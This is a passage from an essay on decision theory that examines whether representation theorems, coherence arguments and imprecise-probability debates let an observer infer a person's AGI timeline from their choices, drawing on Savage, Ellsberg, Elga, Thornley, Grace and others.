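The assumption that options can be mixed is also less realistic for a person than for a foundation. Suppose a graduate has three possible careers. Urgent work scores 10 if AGI is early and 0 if it is late, a doctorate scores 0 and 10, and a general job scores 4 either way. None of these dominates another, but no weights on early and late AGI make the general job the best. If early AGI has a weight of at least one half, urgent work has a weighted score of 5 or more, and otherwise the doctorate scores more than 5. A foundation could put half its staff on urgent work and half on doctorates, and be sure of an average of 5. The graduate could only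 toss a coin between the two, and she would still end up with 10 or 0. Claiming that she should judge the toss by its average assumes part of what the theorem is supposed to support.

Her choice of the general job may still be rational. For example, she may value a score in proportion to its square root. The general job is then worth 2 in either future, while each specialised career is worth about 3.2 in one future and nothing in the other, so if she weights the futures equally, the general job has the higher expected value. To explain her choice, an observer has to find out both how much she values each result and how she weights the futures.

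### Values and probabilities together

Ramsey's 1926 essay showed how to infer both probabilities and utilities from choices among gambles. Suppose a graduate is offered gambles in which a coin toss decides whether she gets a good job or a bad one, and she doesn't otherwise care how the coin lands. If she is indifferent between "good job on heads, bad job on tails" and the reverse, her credence in heads is one half. If the good job scores 1 and the bad job 0, a job she finds exactly as attractive as the coin gamble scores 0.5. Coin gambles between jobs that already have scores can then be used to score other jobs. These scores can be used to measure her other credences. If she is indifferent between a job that scores 0.45 and a gamble that gives her the good job if AGI arrives by 2035 and the bad job if it doesn't, her credence in AGI by 2035 is 0.45.

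The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known result of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He worked in the opposite order, starting with likelihoods. A forecaster might be given a choice between winning a car if AGI arrives by 2035 and winning the same car if people land on Mars by 2035. If she chooses AGI, she thinks it is the likelier of the two. How much she likes cars doesn't matter, because the prize is the same either way. According to Meacham and Weisberg's *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), Savage treated this link between prizes and likelihood as a definition of degree of belief. David Christensen, whom they criticise, treats it as a rule that a rational person ought to follow.

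Savage called anything a person might choose an "act", and described it by what it would lead to in each state of the world. His main postulates, applied to the forecaster, are these:

- She can rank any two acts (a strong assumption in itself), and if she ranks a first above a second and the second above a third, she ranks the first above the third.
- If two plans lead to the same results whenever AGI comes after 2035, her choice between them depends only on what they lead to if it comes by 2035. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
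- If she prefers one result to another, she prefers it whichever future is real.
- If she would rather have a car depend on AGI than on Mars, she would rather have any other prize depend on AGI too.
- There is at least one result that she prefers to another.
- When she prefers one plan to another, she can divide the future into events so unlikely that changing what either plan leads to in any one of them, even to something wonderful or terrible, wouldn't reverse her preference.

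A seventh postulate deals with acts that have infinitely many possible results.

The postulate about unlikely events lets an observer turn comparisons into numbers. Ten coin tosses can produce 1,024 sequences, and the forecaster regards them as equally likely if she doesn't care which one winning the car depends on. Suppose she would rather have the car depend on AGI by 2035 than on any 450 of these sequences, but would rather have it depend on any 470 of them than on AGI by 2035. Her credence in AGI by 2035 then lies between 450/1,024 and 470/1,024, or roughly 0.44 and 0.46. With more tosses, the observer can narrow this range as far as they like.

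Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy the postulates, exactly one set of probabilities and one utility scale describe her as maximising expected utility. (The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature.) This is a much stronger result than the one from the foundation's plan, where a corner could leave a whole range of weights. But it relies on her preferences over every act that anyone could describe, including impossible ones, such as drawing an ordinary pension in a future where AGI has abolished money. An onlooker sees perhaps a few dozen of a person's large decisions, which can narrow down the probabilities but not determine them exactly.

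### A draw from an urn

*A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963), by the statistician Francis Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann, gave a shorter method. It lets a person choose between bets on uncertain events and bets on devices with known odds, such as a roulette wheel. For example, a forecaster could be offered a choice between two bets. One gives her a car at the end of 2035 if AGI has arrived by then, and the other gives her a car on the same day if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If she picks the AGI bet when 30 balls are red, picks the urn when 60 are red, and is indifferent at 45, her credence in AGI by 2035 is 0.45. An observer who starts at 50 red balls and keeps halving the remaining range needs about seven choices to find this number to within a ball. Repeating the procedure for 2030, 2040 and 2050 would trace out her timeline.

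This avoids several of the problems with cash prices. Both options deliver the same prize on the same day, so interest rates make no difference. She stakes no money, so her attitude to losing it doesn't matter either, and nobody has to persuade her to buy and sell at the same price. But she must want the car equally whether or not AGI has arrived, as Savage's postulates also require.

Anscombe and Aumann took their account of known odds from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. They assumed that a person can rank all lotteries consistently, that small enough changes in the odds don't reverse a preference, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which of them she prefers (the independence axiom). From these assumptions they derived only utilities, so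 their theorem can't be used to infer what anyone believes about AGI. To derive beliefs, Anscombe and Aumann applied the theory to tickets on uncertain events as well. They also assumed that improving one prize on a ticket never makes the ticket worse, and that it doesn't matter whether the wheel spins before or after the uncertain event.

Known odds can still help an observer interpret a real decision. In the earlier example of the student choosing between a doctorate and a job, the observer had to know the student's utilities before inferring anything about AGI. The observer could learn them by asking about an imaginary doctorate that a lottery might cancel. If the student would be indifferent between the job and a doctorate with a 30% chance of cancellation, the job is worth 7 on a scale where a finished doctorate is worth 10 and an interrupted one is worth 0.

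### Yudkowsky's case for coherence

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) introduces the laws of coherence that Yudkowsky, its author, mentioned in 2021 when he wrote of people who know them. It begins with someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. They pay a penny to change from mushrooms to pineapple, then accept free swaps to onions and back to mushrooms, so they end up with their original topping and a penny less.

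The essay's hospital example is closer to the foundation's problem. Robert, an administrator with $100 million to spend, cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he succeeds, his choices will look as though he had put a consistent price on a life, because otherwise he could save more lives by moving money from one item to another. The price may not be unique. If he funds everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and nothing that costs more than $600,000, and there are no options in between, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well. He may never think of a number, perhaps because he finds it shameful to price a life. Yudkowsky's refusal to name a year is similar. The essay notes that large, indivisible options complicate the argument, as they did for the graduate.

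Yudkowsky uses trades in apples to make the same point as the example of the three overpriced tickets, that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes mustn't add up to more than 1. His argument assumes that people multiply utilities by some kind of weight, and doesn't show why they should.

The essay uses a version of the Allais paradox, named after the French economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin toss beforehand ends the game half the time. Under the independence axiom, the toss shouldn't change anyone's preference. In the essay's story, a player who holds the $1 million option pays a penny before the toss to switch to the $5 million gamble. If the game continues, they pay another penny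 to switch back, so they have spent two pennies to end up with the option they started with.

This works only on a player who doesn't look ahead. A player who foresaw the second switch would keep the first penny, and one who stuck to the original decision would pay a single penny and get the gamble they wanted. David Lewis's bookmaker had a similar limitation in needing to know the forecaster's plans.

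In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and he doesn't claim to have proved the general result. He names Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument, as far as he understands it, but says he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration. In his one-sentence summary, any rule either matches Bayesian updating from some starting point or is dominated by a rule that does. This summary omits the conditions on losses, evidence and mixing. The examples show, with little mathematics, how a person can waste something they want by trading it at inconsistent rates. They all involve goods such as apples, lives or money, which the person plainly wants more of.

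### Does the forecaster have the number?

A forecaster who switches at 45 red balls acts, in this respect, as if she had a credence of 0.45. This is enough to support a claim about how coherent people behave. But Yudkowsky also claimed to have a distribution, and Meacham and Weisberg deny that a representation theorem can show that anyone has one. They point out that representing a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic doesn't make it a bank teller.

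They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do so, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Applying Savage's theorem to his preferences would give the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, which no longer match his beliefs and desires. Richard Bradley, in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists have seldom separated the problem of justifying claims about rational belief from that of measuring beliefs. The Holmes example is a problem for measurement.

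Even for someone with an ordinary mind, the reading depends on an assumption about how beliefs and desires combine. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), showed that preferences an observer can describe with probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. The coherent forecaster from the betting example has credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in AGI by 2030, in 2031–2040, and later or never. Multiplying each by 9 and adding 1 gives degrees of belief of 4.6, 4.15 and 3.25, on a scale from 1 for impossible to 10 for certain. These add up to 12, although one of the three outcomes is certain to happen and the total should therefore be 10. If she subtracts 1 and divides by 9 whenever she makes a decision, she will make the same choices as before. Meacham and Weisberg offer a stranger formula, 1/(1 − p) − 2, that turns all three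 of her credences into negative numbers. It keeps them in the same order, so it still fits her choices about which event a prize should depend on.

One response is that these are the same beliefs on different scales, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. In his draft paper *Realism and representations in decision theory*, Edward Elliott tries to specify exactly when two descriptions differ only in notation. Zynda concluded that only the features shared by all the descriptions are real features of a person's beliefs. On this view, the forecaster really does think AGI by 2030 is more likely than AGI in 2031–2040, but the difference of 0.05 comes from the choice of scale. Stefánsson (2016), in *What Is ‘Real’ in Probabilism?*, similarly holds that comparative beliefs are psychologically real and more basic than numerical ones.

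Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much, because we could no longer say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, or that one person is more confident than someone else. They note that people would quickly stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but would hesitate between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. The sizes of the gaps in confidence seem to explain why.

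We can still learn a lot about timelines from comparisons, though. Yudkowsky's "well before 2050" requires only the belief that AGI by some such date is more likely than not. Comparisons can also show that two people disagree, if one thinks AGI before 2029 is more likely than not and the other thinks it is less likely than not. They can't show how far apart the two people's probabilities are unless each person also compares AGI with something like the urn.

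In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object to defining beliefs by choices at all. They imagine a Zen monk who is confident of some things and doubtful of others but indifferent among all outcomes. He has no preferences from which to derive probabilities, yet he still has beliefs. They conclude that degree of belief is a basic concept, which choices can provide evidence for but can't define. Similarly, a retired researcher who follows AI closely but has no decisions left to make might have a timeline that no behaviour would reveal.

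Interpretationists, among them David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, reply that having certain beliefs and desires is just being someone whose behaviour those beliefs and desires explain best. We can say that a friend expects AGI soon without first finding a number in her head. Besides her choices, an interpreter considers what she has read and says, and prefers a simple account in which she mostly believes what her evidence supports. This helps with several of the hard cases. The monk's conversation would reveal his beliefs, and an interpreter would reject Zynda's scale because it needs an extra step to produce the same choices. Interpretationists can also say that either Holmes would soon talk and scheme like Moriarty or his beliefs hadn't changed.

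The reply works only if maximising expected utility is the best explanation of what people do, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that it isn't. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people reliably make the Allais choices, and Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found preferences that seem circular. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Psychological theories built to fit this behaviour, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, predict it better than expected utility theory does. An interpreter could count the shopper's love of a bargain as part of their utility, but if utility has to include every bias and impulse, it no longer measures what the person wants.

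So the theorems alone can't establish that Yudkowsky has a distribution. The interpretationist case for it is reasonable if it draws on what he has written and read as well as on what he chooses, and if it is only for a rough distribution, which is all he claimed to have. Meacham and Weisberg add that anyone who retreats to "acts as if" doesn't need the theorem, because the claim then means only that the person's preferences obey the postulates. That seems too hasty from an observer's point of view, because without the weights from the foundation's two projects, the observer couldn't have predicted what it would do about a third.

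### Goals that fit any conduct

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has used an older observation to argue that coherence alone implies almost nothing about behaviour. Whatever a creature does, even if it only twitches on the ground, it maximises the expected value of *some* utility function. One such function gives 1 if the creature does exactly what it in fact does in each situation, where a situation includes the entire history of the world up to then, and 0 if it does anything else.

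Shah was writing about whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals, but his point also casts doubt on any attempt to infer a person's timeline from their behaviour. Suppose a man leaves a doctorate because he thinks AGI is near, enrols on another the next month, and then leaves that one too. An observer who can describe outcomes as finely as they like can say that he wanted exactly this sequence, and his behaviour will then fit any timeline. The pizza example fails in the same way if the customer thought changing their mind was worth a penny. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come back, whom the airline hasn't exploited because the traveller wanted a trip.

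Grace accepts that an observer can excuse any behaviour in this way, but argues that coherence still makes a difference, because the agent has actual preferences and the excuse may not match them. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that excludes those classes. The program might have valued that exact sequence. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change.

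Her other objection is that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, while an observer usually wants to know what is probable. Few people care about an exact sequence of enrolments and withdrawals. Most care about things such as income, status, safety and interesting work, and when they resolve a conflict among these wants, the result is likely to be a more consistent version of the same wants. An observer of timelines can therefore rule out the bizarre utility functions, but only by using some knowledge of people, because the postulates allow them.

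Real planners may not make their preferences fully coherent. Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written for AI Impacts, lists four conditions for an incoherent agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to bother with, the prospect of that loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and it must be able to change its preferences. The pressure to become coherent may often be too weak to matter. Grace notes that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of such pressure.

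The first difficulty with plans about AGI is detecting the waste. A shopper who pays for a series of trades that leaves her where she started can see how much money she has lost. The foundation with two projects will face either early AGI or late AGI, and in neither case will its accounts show the extra unit of preparation it could have had. It would find the waste only if somebody compared the exchange rates in the two projects.

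## Whether a forecaster must have a single distribution

A forecaster might have no single credence in AGI by a given date and still never waste anything. Yudkowsky's argument seems to omit this possibility and allow only that either some implicit distribution fits what she does or her conduct is self-defeating.

Suppose a forecaster will buy a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2035 only for less than 30 cents, and will sell one only for more than 60 cents. No bookmaker can be sure of a profit from her, because someone with a credence of 0.45 would accept every trade she accepts, and the converse Dutch book theorem shows that such a person cannot be trapped into a guaranteed loss. Yet there is no price at which she would both buy and sell. Philosophers call her credence imprecise and represent it by a range (here 0.30 to 0.60) or, more fully, by a set of probability distributions.

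The ends of a forecaster's range must still be consistent with the prices she would accept on the opposite bet. If 60 cents is the least she would take for a $1 ticket on "AGI by 2035", she should pay at most 40 cents for one on "no AGI by 2035", because the two trades are equivalent. If she would instead pay 75 cents for the "no AGI" ticket and 29 cents for the "AGI" ticket, a bookmaker could sell her both for $1.04 and later pay out only $1.

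### A committee of forecasters

The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book popularised the term "imprecise probability", built his theory on buying and selling prices like hers. The philosopher Isaac Levi started from sets of distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. One member might extrapolate from the price of computing power and another from past disappointments. Levi also includes every weighted average of two members' distributions, since each is a possible way to settle their disagreement. Every member conditionalises on new evidence.

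Under Levi's rule, a person may choose an option if at least one member of the committee thinks it best, subject to further conditions that depend on what the person values. With a single credence, the student choosing between a doctorate and a job should enrol only if she gives AGI less than a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. If her committee's estimates run from 20% to 45%, some members favour the doctorate and others the job, so she may do either. An observer who sees her enrol can conclude only that her lowest estimate is at most 30%. If she takes the job instead, the observer can conclude only that her highest estimate is at least 30%.

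According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, many readers credit the statistician I. J. Good with a different picture, a "black box" model in which the mind contains a precise probability that its owner can't look at directly. The box gives out only judgements such as "this is more likely than that". Yudkowsky's account of a distribution whose median he has never tried to extract sounds much like this.

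Levi thought a forecaster might not have a single probability. A person could calmly decide, after looking at the evidence, that any exact figure would be arbitrary. More computing power wouldn't help, because the evidence itself doesn't support an exact figure. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates this idea before attacking it. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and it is hard to say how confident anyone should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga also quotes John Maynard Keynes, who thought there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of certain long-range events, including "the obsolescence of a new invention". The arrival of AGI would belong among these events.

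### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that don't fit any single set of probabilities. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In each case they prefer the bet whose odds they know.

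Let *r*, *b* and *y* be their credences in the three colours. The first preference requires *r* > *b*. The second requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and so *b* > *r*. No single distribution satisfies both. A set of distributions whose probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3 can explain the choices, if the person judges each bet by the distribution in the set that is least favourable to it.

An observer who measures credence with an urn of 100 balls would get conflicting results from a forecaster who judges bets this way. Suppose her range for AGI by 2035 is 0.30 to 0.60. If the observer offers her a car on the condition that AGI arrives by then, she prefers to bet on drawing a red ball once the urn holds more than 30 of them, which suggests a credence of 0.30. If the condition is that AGI does *not* arrive by then, she switches once the urn holds more than 40, which suggests a credence in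 AGI of 0.60. An observer who ran only one of these tests would wrongly report a single precise credence.

It is unsettled how common this is. The encyclopedia cites experiments in which Ellsberg's pattern was rarer than people had thought. It also reports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's suggestion that subjects suspect a trick, since anyone who offers a bet may know something the subjects don't. That suspicion would be reasonable if an employee of an AI company offered a bet on AGI.

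*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) examines an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided money among three assets, each of which paid out in one of three possible outcomes. The subjects knew that one outcome had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split. Only 20 people's choices were perfectly consistent with maximising any utility function, and nobody's were perfectly consistent with expected utility. When errors that cost less than a tenth of the budget were allowed, expected utility fitted 29% of the subjects. The looser requirements for models with several distributions fitted 68%, although looser requirements can't fit fewer people. In a more direct comparison, a simple model of aversion to unknown odds did better for 43% of the subjects, and models with fixed probabilities did better for 45%. An observer therefore can't safely assume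 either that a stranger has a single distribution or that she has a range of them.

### Options that nobody has ranked

The single distribution depends on an assumption called completeness, which is that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The forecaster with a range seems to violate this assumption. When offered $45 or a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2035, she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

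The usual way to tell the difference is to improve one option slightly. Someone with a credence of exactly 0.45 is indifferent between the ticket and $45, so she will take $46 over the ticket. The forecaster with a range still can't decide at $46, or at $50. The same test works for a graduate torn between a doctorate and a job in AI safety. If a small signing bonus doesn't settle the matter, she was probably never indifferent. The test needs some care, though, because a person who ignores small sums would give the same answers. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact conditions of rationality under which such tests reveal incomplete preferences.

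A forecaster who has to choose between two options may pick one without preferring it. If she would have been equally ready to pick the other option after it was slightly improved, an observer can learn very little from her choice.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes a claim from Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, which is roughly that an agent must be following a dominated strategy if no consistent ordering of preferences fits its behaviour. His main objection concerns completeness. He argues that none of the theorems cited for the claim shows that a person with incomplete preferences will follow a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's both assume completeness, and neither mentions dominated strategies. Wald's does mention them, but it assumes losses that already rank every result in a given state. The Dutch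 book theorem constrains only credences, not preferences.

The forecaster could lose money in two trades. Suppose she swaps $45 for the $100 ticket, having no preference against doing so. If she then sells the ticket for $44, again with no preference against it, she is a dollar poorer whatever happens with AGI. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Having given up $45, she would refuse $44. This doesn't require her to act against her preferences, because she never preferred $44 to the ticket. He assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming and that she can think ahead.

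The policy can mislead an observer. After paying $45 for the ticket and refusing $44 for it, she looks like someone with a credence of at least 0.45. Had she declined the ticket at $45, she would also have declined it at $46, and would have looked like someone with a credence of at most 0.45. Either record fits a precise number, but that number comes from an arbitrary first choice, and the observer would be wrong to think she had held it all along.

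### Replies to Thornley

Some replies concern Thornley's title. One commenter said that by the same reasoning there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since Kenneth Arrow's has assumptions too. Thornley answered that he had taken his definition of a coherence theorem from earlier writers, and that no theorem satisfies it. Another commenter offered a small theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a price for switching between any two situations, and no cycle of switches makes it lose money. If it would pay to go from one situation to a second, and from the second to a third, then someone would have to pay it to go from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the proof. But the theorem doesn't show that an agent's preferences must be complete, because an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences.

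*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, gives a more constructive reply. They imagine an agent that moves from state to state and cares only about where it ends up. They prove that some ways of moving can be best only if the agent values every final state equally. Their example is an agent that could go anywhere but always stays where it is. Staying can't always be best if one state is better than another, because an agent in the worse state would do better to move.

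This proof doesn't depend on anyone exploiting the agent, so it avoids the objection that real people don't meet money-pumpers. It also answers Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function, because it assumes the agent values only the final state, not the route to it. But the theorem involves no uncertainty and derives no probabilities. Wentworth and Lorell say that uncertainty about the current state would break the proof.

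The theorem also does not show that incomplete preferences are wasteful. For example, a researcher at an AI laboratory might turn down a university job, but if she had started at the university, she would have turned down the laboratory job even with a pay rise. At the laboratory, she would accept the same rise. These three choices can all be best for her only if the rise is worth nothing to her, so she counts as incoherent about money under the theorem, even though she never gives up a job for a worse one.

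The philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to show directly that she must lose. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) he constructs a series of offers designed to catch even someone who thinks ahead. Adapted to the forecaster, who starts with $45, it runs as follows:

1. She can pay $1 and stop, keeping $44.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $2 and stop, keeping $43.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap her $45 for the $100 ticket.
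4. If she refuses that too, she can swap her $45 for the ticket and a debt of $1.

She works backwards. At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, since she can't rank $45 against the ticket with a debt. So at the third offer she should take the ticket, because waiting might leave her with the ticket and a debt, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the ticket. At the second offer she therefore chooses between $43 and the ticket, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer could then leave her with $43, and can't lead to anything she prefers to $44. So she accepts the first offer and pays the dollar, though she could have kept the whole $45 by refusing all four offers.

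The forecaster can easily answer this by deciding to refuse four times and then doing so. Gustafsson replies that by the fourth offer, the options she has refused are gone, and a rational person considers only what is still available. Letting the lost options influence her would be like finishing a bad meal because she has paid for it. Thornley's policy, however, requires her to remember those options. The argument for completeness therefore depends on a principle that defenders of incomplete preferences reject, and that principle seems no more secure than completeness itself.

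Gustafsson adds that his argument isn't meant to show that incomplete preferences are likely to do harm. He thinks a person's rationality can't depend on whether she happens to meet a money-pumper. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) instead derives completeness from principles about which gambles are better. The paper acknowledges that a reader could reject one of these principles, and that some rankings of infinite outcomes must be either incomplete or impossible to describe in finite terms.

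### Two good bets refused

Elga's argument is about beliefs, and it needs no trickster. Suppose somebody offers the forecaster a $100 ticket on "AGI by 2035" for $40, and immediately afterwards offers to buy such a ticket from her for $50. She knows about both offers in advance, cares only about money and won't change her mind about AGI in between. Taking both would earn her $10 for certain. But she buys only below $30 and sells only above $60, so she refuses both. (Elga's own example is a pair of bets on something like rain, with a sure gain of $5.)

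No one with a precise credence would refuse both bets. She should sell if her credence is below 0.50 and buy if it is above 0.40, and every credence meets at least one of these conditions. Elga concludes that anyone who defends ranges of credence needs a rule that forbids refusing both bets, and he argues that no good rule does.

The rules of Levi and Walley permit it, and Levi accepted this consequence. Under a rule of betting by the midpoint of her range, 0.45, she would earn the $10. But Elga questions why evidence too thin to justify an exact credence should justify an exact price. Another proposal is that refusing the first bet narrows her range to 0.40 or less, so that she will then sell at $50. Her beliefs about AGI would then change because of her own choice, without any new evidence about AGI.

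She could instead plan to accept the second bet if she refuses the first. Elga objects that the second bet has the same consequences whether or not anybody offered her the first, and she cares only about consequences. He says a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a bare rule against breaking mirrors. He and Gustafsson rely on much the same idea, that past choices can't matter to someone who doesn't care about them. Thornley's policy faces the same objection, because it would have her accept the second bet on the grounds that she turned down a sure $10 when she refused the first.

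In *Unsharp sharpness*, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich defend a rule that Elga had wrongly dismissed, which is to choose the option with the highest minimum expected value across the committee. If the forecaster buys the ticket for $40, she will then sell it for $50, because selling secures $10 while keeping the ticket could be worth as little as 0.30 × $100 − $40 = −$10. If she refuses to buy, she will also refuse to sell, because selling without having bought could be worth as little as $50 − 0.60 × $100 = −$10. She foresees both outcomes, so she buys, because buying leads to a sure $10 and refusing leads to nothing.

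Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that his argument does not defeat this rule. He pointed out that the rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information, which would be a serious fault for a forecaster.

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, doubts that people with imprecise credences can foresee their own choices. Most people, asked whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets, would waver before answering and could easily have given the opposite answer. She argues that bets at odds within a person's range of credences are similar. A person might accept one on a whim and refuse it five minutes later, with no change in her evidence. If so, the forecaster can't predict her own response to the second offer, and the defence fails. Mahtani thinks the proposals about plans or whole sequences of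 choices might still work, if someone can answer Elga's objections to them.

Other philosophers reject his demands. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that he assumes too much about rationality, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts, 2013) says the argument fails if imprecise credence is a kind of vagueness. Levi held that no argument from a series of choices over time is valid, but *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (Rabinowicz) disputes this.

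Elga does seem right that a forecaster who sees both bets side by side would be foolish to refuse both. But she can avoid that by noticing the sure $10 and taking it, which hardly requires a precise credence in AGI by 2035. And if Elga is also right about perfect rationality, he has shown only that her credence should be some exact number, not which number it should be.

### One timeline at work, another at home

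The forecaster has been careful so far, but many people are not. A researcher planning her work might pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2035, yet sell the same ticket for 20 cents when planning her family's finances. She might never notice the difference, because at work she talks to colleagues who expect AGI soon, and at home nobody mentions it.

A bookmaker who knew both her prices could buy the ticket from her at home, sell it to her at work and keep the 40-cent difference. Without him, she may never lose anything. Grace, in her reconstruction of the coherence argument, allows that an incoherent agent may never face the situations in which it does worse. Economists sometimes measure inconsistency in shopping records by the profit an ideal trader could have made. In *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024), in each period the trader sells the shopper what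 she bought then and buys from her, at that period's prices, what she bought in another. The calculated profit can be large even if the shopper never met such a trader.

The researcher could still lose money without a bookmaker. If her employer offered a bonus payable only if AGI arrives by 2035, and she gave up $60 of salary for each $100 of it, while her family sold a similar $100 claim for $20, they would lose $40 whether or not AGI arrived by then. Wentworth and Lorell are right that people face choices in ordinary life without any bookmaker. But to show a loss like this, two of those choices must concern the same futures and the same goods, and a research project and a mortgage are seldom so easy to compare.

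No single distribution fits her record, either. If the stakes are known, her choices at work make sense only if her credence is at least 0.60, and her choices at home only if it is at most 0.20. An average of 0.40 would predict her behaviour badly in both places. An observer would do better to give her two timelines, one for each setting.

A single range from 0.20 to 0.60 would also fit, since under Levi's rule some member of the committee would approve of each choice. If she keeps separate timelines for work and home, her choices should be consistent within each setting, but if she has one wide range, they may waver in both, as Mahtani expects. To tell which she has, the observer would need to see several choices in each setting and rule out a change of mind in between.

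Some inconsistency is unavoidable because nobody has the time or brainpower to check a new decision against every other decision they have made or might make. Gustafsson doesn't ask for this. He compares a person to a calculator, which can work out any sum someone enters without storing a list of sums. Yudkowsky could likewise have a way of producing a timeline without having one stored. But people's methods often give different answers when the same question is asked in a different form, as in the example of the three overpriced tickets.

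### What is left of the dilemma

The dilemma holds for a forecaster who can rank all her options and avoids every needless loss. If the theorems' other conditions are also met, a single set of weights fits her choices. The dilemma does not hold for a careful forecaster with a range of probabilities, who can avoid such losses without having settled on any distribution. An inconsistent forecaster risks defeating her own aims, but whether she actually loses depends on the choices she faces.

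Yudkowsky's remark that planners weigh some futures more than others requires much less than a single distribution. The members of a committee might all think AGI will probably arrive before 2050 but disagree about the year. Similarly, a forecaster whose probability of AGI by 2035 ranges from 0.30 to 0.60 could truthfully say that she has several implicit medians, some before 2035 and some after.

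## Why choices mix how likely a future is with how much it matters

Even if a forecaster has a single, exact timeline distribution and never makes an inconsistent choice, an observer who saw every choice she made could still get her timeline wrong. Her choices depend only on the product of each future's probability and how much is at stake for her in it, so the observer cannot separate the two from her choices alone.

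The foundation with a training programme and a policy office treated one unit of preparation for AGI before 2035 ("early") as worth two units of preparation for later AGI. Four directors with very different beliefs would all run it that way. In the table, a unit's value is how much good it does if the future it prepares for happens.

| Director | Credence in early AGI | Value of an early unit | Value of a late unit | Early product | Late product |
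|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 8 | 1 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.90 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Director A thinks early AGI is unlikely but that preparation would do enormous good if it came. Director D is almost sure that AGI will come early and thinks preparation can do little about it. All four directors would accept and reject exactly the same projects, so an observer couldn't tell them apart even after seeing their decisions on a thousand projects.

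This holds for any number of futures. Write u(a, s) for the utility of action *a* in future *s*, so that the expected utility of *a* is the sum of p(s)u(a, s) over all the futures. Now choose any positive number k(s) for each future, and define new probabilities and utilities:

p′(s) = p(s)k(s)/K, where K is the sum of p(s)k(s) over all the futures

u′(a, s) = u(a, s)/k(s)

Dividing by K makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply p′(s) by u′(a, s), the k(s) cancels and leaves p(s)u(a, s)/K. The new expected utility of every action is therefore the old one divided by K. Since K is the same positive number for every action, the ranking of actions doesn't change, so every choice stays the same. For example, setting k to 1 for early AGI and 8 for late AGI turns Director C into Director A.

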